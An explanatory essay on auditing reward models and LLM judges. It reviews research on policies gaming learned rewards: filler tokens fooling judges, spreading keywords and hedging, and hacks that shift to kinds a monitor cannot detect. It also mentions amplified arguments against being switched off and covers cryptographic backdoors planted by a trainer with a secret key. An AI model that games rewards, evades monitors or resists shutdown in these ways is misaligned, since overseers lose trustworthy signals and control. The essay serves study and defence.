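Some failures escape because no tester tries the input that causes them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that would let anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

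Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and that a tester will then be unable to find even one input on which the original and the altered classifier differ. The theorem depends on these conditions:

- The trainer plants the backdoor deliberately and keeps the key secret.
- Secure digital signatures exist. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption, and much of the internet's security already depends on it.
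- The tester has a realistic amount of computing time. In formal terms, the test must run in polynomial time.
- The tester can submit inputs and see the outputs, but can't inspect the classifier's weights.

The theorem is about classifiers, but choosing the better of two responses is a classification task, so the same limit should apply to reward models and LLM judges. It affects searches and property tests equally, because both work by submitting inputs. Guiding a search by the scores doesn't help, because the backdoored and clean versions give the same output on every input the tester tries, so the scores don't show whether the search is getting closer. If a developer buys a reward model from a company it doesn't trust, no audit of the scores alone can guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

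The rule of three still holds, because it bounds the failure rate on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain a backdoor trigger by chance.

The theorem is much less worrying for ordinary biases. It shows only that testers can't tell the altered model from the original. If the original overrates bold text, the altered model does too, and a search can find that bias as easily in either. Nobody designed ordinary biases to resist detection. They come from flawed data or training, and audits have already found many of them.

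A policy trained only on the scores should not find the backdoor by accident, because its training is another efficient procedure without the key. The danger comes from people who have the key, such as a company that trained the judge used to rank its products against competitors'.

Inspecting the weights may reveal some backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues also give two constructions for simpler kinds of network that resist inspection. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under further cryptographic assumptions, a tester who has the weights and all the training data still can't detect the backdoor. They did not prove this for transformers, the networks behind reward models and LLM judges.

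A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. This requires knowing roughly how large the secret changes to the input are. Further training may not help, because backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

### When people disagree about the right score

Suppose a user asks whether the voting age should be 16. One response argues for the change, and the other sets out both sides. Of the people who label the pair, 70% belong to a group that chooses the balanced response 90% of the time, and the other 30% to a group that chooses it 20% of the time. Overall, the balanced response wins 69% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly scores it $\ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80$ points higher.

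A reward model would score the balanced response 2.2 points higher if trained only on the larger group's choices, and 1.4 points lower if trained only on the smaller group's. An auditor will find nothing wrong with the combined model's ranking if the reviewers come from the larger group, but will report a failure if they come from the smaller one.

Neither audit method can settle this. A search inherits the preference of its judge. A specification-driven audit could require that political answers never take sides, but most of the smaller group would reject that property. In one unclear case from Wang and colleagues' search, the reward model gave higher scores to political answers with a sentence on "what would change my view", while the judge's verdicts were mixed. Readers would disagree about whether that sentence is honest or padding.

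A metamorphic relation can expose unequal treatment of two political parties without requiring the tester to decide which party is right. The tester could swap the parties' names in both the prompt and the response and require the score to stay about the same. But if the response correctly says that one party passed a law and the other opposed it, the swap makes the response false, and the score should change.

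Similar disagreements affect judgments of harm. In *Whose View of Safety*, Rastogi et al. (2025) used 1,000 prompts and collected many ratings of the AI-generated images for each, from people in many demographic groups. Views of what was harmful differed between groups in ways that depended on the context, and also differed from the results of conventional safety evaluations. The study covers images instead of text, but a single average score would hide the same kind of disagreement in a reward model.

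Agreement among language models isn't a neutral standard. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. Reference answers exposed those errors, but a question about which political response is better has none.

Experts in one field can disagree almost as much. In TASTE, researchers' initial preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, which covered 65 of the 353 comparisons. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work. Keeping only confident judgments gives a cleaner benchmark but removes many of the cases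 in which the right score is disputed, so an audit that does this can't show how a reward model handles them.

### Independent oracles, expert labels and access to internals

The best defence against a shared fault is an oracle that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the response, such as running a program on a thorough set of tests or looking up a quotation. Disputes about values have no such oracle, but many persuasive errors are about facts that somebody can check.

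For some claims, an auditor can prove that two models share errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check showed without any labels that at least 11% were. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

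Expert labels can reveal these cases if the auditor sends the experts the right responses. In many audits, people review only the failures that a judge has reported, so the experts never see the errors that the judge missed. An auditor could instead give them a random sample of scores that passed. If 10% of those scores are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error, which the experts can notice if they have enough time. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small set of trusted labels, which they use to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. They used 100 such labels to look for a better voting method on eight other datasets, but they selected simple majority voting every time. The labels therefore seem more useful for measuring shared errors than for choosing a voting method that corrects them.

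Access to the training data can reveal a biased pattern in labellers' choices, but not the preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model.

Tools that read a model's internals have a mixed record. One probe detected planted sabotage in a model's programs almost perfectly, but Wen and colleagues found that a similar method did little better than chance on programs from a model they had trained themselves. A method that finds planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise naturally. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their written answers, and 9.1% when judged by probes. The drop came from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

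These tools can also inherit the fault they are meant to find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers built the oracles from models with a planted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle often missed its own fixation but detected the other. An auditor who builds such a tool from the reward model's base model could have the same problem.

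Model internals may be most useful for deciding which claims experts should check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank which of the claims accepted by two models were most likely to be false. Given one false claim and one true claim, it ranked the false one as riskier 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector is too weak to replace an expert, but it could help an auditor with few expert hours find more shared errors than checking a random sample would.

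## Whether a discovered failure matters once a model is trained on the score

An audit can prove that a reward model overrates some response, but a developer also needs to know whether a policy trained on the score will learn to produce such responses, and how much harm they would do. Triple spaces clearly raise Skywork-V2-8B's scores on some topics, but language models almost never write them, and they would only annoy users. Skywork-V2-8B also prefers invented details. A policy could learn to produce these more easily, because language models already invent things, and they could do real damage.

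### How optimisation makes a rare flaw common

Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 1,000 responses and always receives the top score. Best-of-N then returns a flawed response whenever the N samples include one, which has the probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

| N | Chance that the user receives the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The same formula gives an auditor's chance of finding a rare failure with random tests. Best-of-N sampling also draws outputs at random, but when it hits the failure, it returns the failed output to the user.

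Most flaws don't guarantee the top score. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve and the flaw adds one standard deviation, best-of-1,000 returns a flawed response less than 2% of the time, though that is still about 16 times the rate before selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a long, wrong mathematics answer that scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. If the other 15 responses in a best-of-16 selection were typical, this answer would have the top score 97% of the time.

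Reinforcement learning can go further, because each round of training changes what the policy writes in the next. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The optimiser makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 15 responses in a group score 2 and one flawed response scores 6, the average is 2.25. The flawed response then has an advantage of 3.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Only the flawed response becomes more likely, so later groups will probably contain more responses like it.

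A training run also draws far more samples than most audits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for 200 steps with 512 responses per step, or 102,400 responses in all. Even if the policy never changed, a flaw that occurs in one in 100,000 responses would have a 64% chance of appearing at least once. In the paper's clinical counselling run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In its creative writing run, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

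### Biases that a policy may never reach

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may not learn some of the biases they found, because the responses that show them are too far from what it normally writes. They add that it is hard to predict whether or when a given bias will emerge.

A flaw in the score can affect training only if the policy writes outputs that trigger it. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 30-billion-parameter policy attempted a task 156 times and scored zero for partial progress every time. A reward for partial progress would have given every attempt an advantage of zero and taught the policy nothing. *RLVP* points out that a developer can check for this before training with a handful of samples, but a handful is too few to rule out a rare flaw. By the rule of three, even 156 samples without the flaw are compatible with a rate of nearly 2%. At that rate,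 a run like Baldo and colleagues' would sample the flaw about 2,000 times.

The other obstacle is the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. If β is the weight of the penalty and the flaw adds Δ points to otherwise similar responses, ideal training would multiply the odds of the flaw by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose triple spaces add 1.2 points, roughly what Wang and colleagues measured on political questions, and the initial policy writes them in one response in a million. The rate rises only to about one in 91,000 with β at 0.5, but to 14% with β at 0.1. With much weaker penalties, the formula predicts triple spaces nearly everywhere, but at the initial rate, a run of 100,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of including even one to reinforce.

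Whether a failure matters also depends on how a policy could reach it during training. Wang and colleagues' search reached triple spaces through spelling errors and doubled words, both of which lowered the reward model's score. Training on the score would steer a policy away from both, though the policy might reach triple spaces another way.

There is also a theoretical reason why auditing the reward model alone can't show whether a failure will matter in training. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues. If the possible policies include every small variation on some policy, any unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, for example by rating them all the same. If there are only finitely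 many policies, under a mild condition some imperfect proxy is always both useful and unhackable. The same faulty reward can therefore be safe for one set of policies and exploitable for a larger one.

### Faults that training exposed first

Training a policy on a learned objective is also a search for faults in that objective, and any fault it finds is one that a policy can reach. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a fault by accident while training a policy on reasoning problems, with an LLM judge comparing each answer with a reference solution. The run collapsed, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of generic opening phrases with no reasoning, yet the judge kept marking them correct.

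After this accidental discovery, the researchers ran a planned audit. They tested ten nearly empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five benchmarks. On a benchmark covering many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter judge from the collapsed run accepted them 51% of the time on average. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 9%, GPT-4o about 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%. These judges are now old, but the comparison gives reason not to assume that a larger judge is harder to fool.

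To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, although the added data contained none of them.

Some reward faults affect released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problem. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI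 traced the cause only after users and staff had noticed the habit.

### A keyword that the reward models scored lower

In the goblin case, the reward favoured the words that spread. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that selection can also spread a word that the reward model scores lower.

To make mentions of "AI" correlate with good quality, they trained a policy to write two kinds of response when a prompt contains "can you". One kind is accurate and safe but keeps mentioning "AI", even when it is irrelevant. The other tells the user to do something harmful and doesn't mention "AI".

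GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response contained the keyword "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Human labellers produced a similar pattern, at 36.1% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the keyword itself, since it chose the response without it 79.4% of the time when two responses had similar content.

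A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the keyword, and scored the response containing it higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning on that score raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. A test for this one attribute would have warned the developer.

It would not have helped in the next experiment, where Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four public ones, including Skywork-V2-8B, that had not been trained on the policy's responses. They tested each model on 1,000 matched pairs that differed mainly in the keyword, then used it for best-of-N selection.

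| Reward model | Preferred the keyword in matched pairs | Mean score in best-of-N, with keyword | Mean score in best-of-N, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

All four usually preferred the version without the keyword, but on average they gave higher scores to the policy's responses that contained it. With each of them, the keyword became more common as N grew.

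The two results are consistent because the gap between sampled responses has two parts:

$$\text{gap in mean score} = \text{effect of the keyword} + \text{effect of everything that comes with it}$$

In the matched pairs, the keyword lowered Skywork-V2-8B's mean score from 7.70 to 3.18, a loss of about 4.5 points. Among the policy's own responses, those with the keyword scored about 31.1 points higher. If the keyword lowers the score by the same amount in both settings, the better advice that came with it added about 35.6 points. Best-of-N selects responses by total score, which combines both effects.

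A further experiment supports this explanation. When responses with the keyword were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

The matched-pair test gave a correct answer about the reward model, but it doesn't show that a policy won't learn the keyword. Selection can act on the keyword's correlation with other features of a response, and matched pairs deliberately remove that correlation. To predict the effect of selection, an auditor should sample responses from the policy the developer intends to train and compare how often the attribute appears in the top-scoring responses and in all responses. This comparison combines the attribute's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it, which is appropriate here because selection acts on them together.

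The four reward models may have scored the responses correctly, since safe advice that mentions AI too often is better than harmful advice, and the policy rarely produced anything better than either. But the same process, with reward models trained on the policy's own responses, also amplified sexist claims, advertising for Tesla and Coca-Cola, and the model's arguments against being switched off. Hahm and colleagues built these correlations on purpose and made most of them extreme. As they note, it is an open question whether anything similar arises in ordinary training.

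### Score gaps between equally good responses

The keyword spread because responses differed in quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, study the opposite case, in which equally good responses get different scores. They call this oversensitivity and argue that a policy can exploit it. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, any difference in advantage must come from something other than correctness, and the optimiser will still reinforce it.

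They propose two measures. Let $u$ be a response's true quality, in whole-number levels, so that equally good responses have the same value. For a tolerance ε,

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. A reward model can rank every good response above every bad one and still be very oversensitive. For example, if good responses score anywhere from 2 to 3 and bad ones from 0 to 1, two good responses will hardly ever have the same score.

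One prompt in the paper is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles, but the reward model Skywork V1 scored their names −8.2 and −1.7. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, received −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year. With a tolerance of 3 points, discriminative ability on this prompt was 83% and specificity only 25%.

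Viswanathan and colleagues measured four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 that has several right answers per prompt, with the tolerance set at 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. They also tested a remedy that gives the same whole-number reward to responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount. To estimate how uncertain each score is, they scored each response several times with a random 2% of the network's units switched off.

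| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Specificity, original | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four were good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but gave clearly different scores to most pairs of equally good answers. Grouping helped, but for GRM it also erased many differences that mattered.

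To test whether a policy would exploit such gaps, the researchers trained a reward model on two kinds of comparison. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, both were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on this reward model first got better at following instructions, then worse as the hedging spread. One policy correctly answered a riddle with "a casino", but later in training it scattered "possibly" throughout its reply. Grouped rewards greatly reduced hedging and preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions.

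This is good evidence that a small preference between equal responses can cause reward hacking, but the researchers planted the preference. The evidence from existing reward models is weaker. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction following, and made no clear difference in the other 14. Each setting had only three runs. With Skywork V2 and the stronger of two drift penalties, the average on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after one run failed. Viswanathan and colleagues don't count this as a regression because the standard deviation was 28 points, but a result this noisy isn't evidence that grouping is safe either.

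A stock phrase that raises a reward model's score by 0.2 points matters little when responses differ by several points in quality. Once most of a policy's responses are equally good, the phrase may be the most consistent difference left for the optimiser to reinforce. If so, auditors should be less tolerant of small biases in reward models that will train strong policies.

### How much harm follows

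Baldo and colleagues estimated the harm by testing their policies on outside benchmarks during training. In clinical counselling, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising. The largest drop was on the part of the benchmark that covers natural, unformulaic language. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

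Much of this harm came from repetition. Baldo and colleagues note that one reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a counsellor who begins most replies that way is not a good one. An oracle that checks one response or one pair at a time will miss this harm. In Wang and colleagues' final test, for example, "Hope this helps!" didn't count as a bias because the judge showed no overall preference between responses with the phrase and the same responses without it. An auditor has to look at many responses from the same policy together to catch such habits.

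Baldo and colleagues' remedy does this during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and looks for an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second model then checks every response for the habits found so far, and the response loses 0.5 points for each one it shows. With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them. The model that proposed the penalties was also the benchmark's judge, which could have inflated the gain, but the gain was even larger with another judge, Kimi K3, from 3.54 to 4.06. The method can't prevent a fault from appearing, because it finds only habits that the policy has already begun to show.

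The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that illustrated the discovered faults. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy exploited mostly different faults. Bukharin and colleagues' repaired reward models did withstand a repeat of the attack that had exposed their faults, but a policy in ordinary training isn't limited to one kind of attack.

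Penalties can have a similar effect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that when a monitor could detect only some kinds of reward hacking, penalising those kinds led policies to converge on the undetectable ones.
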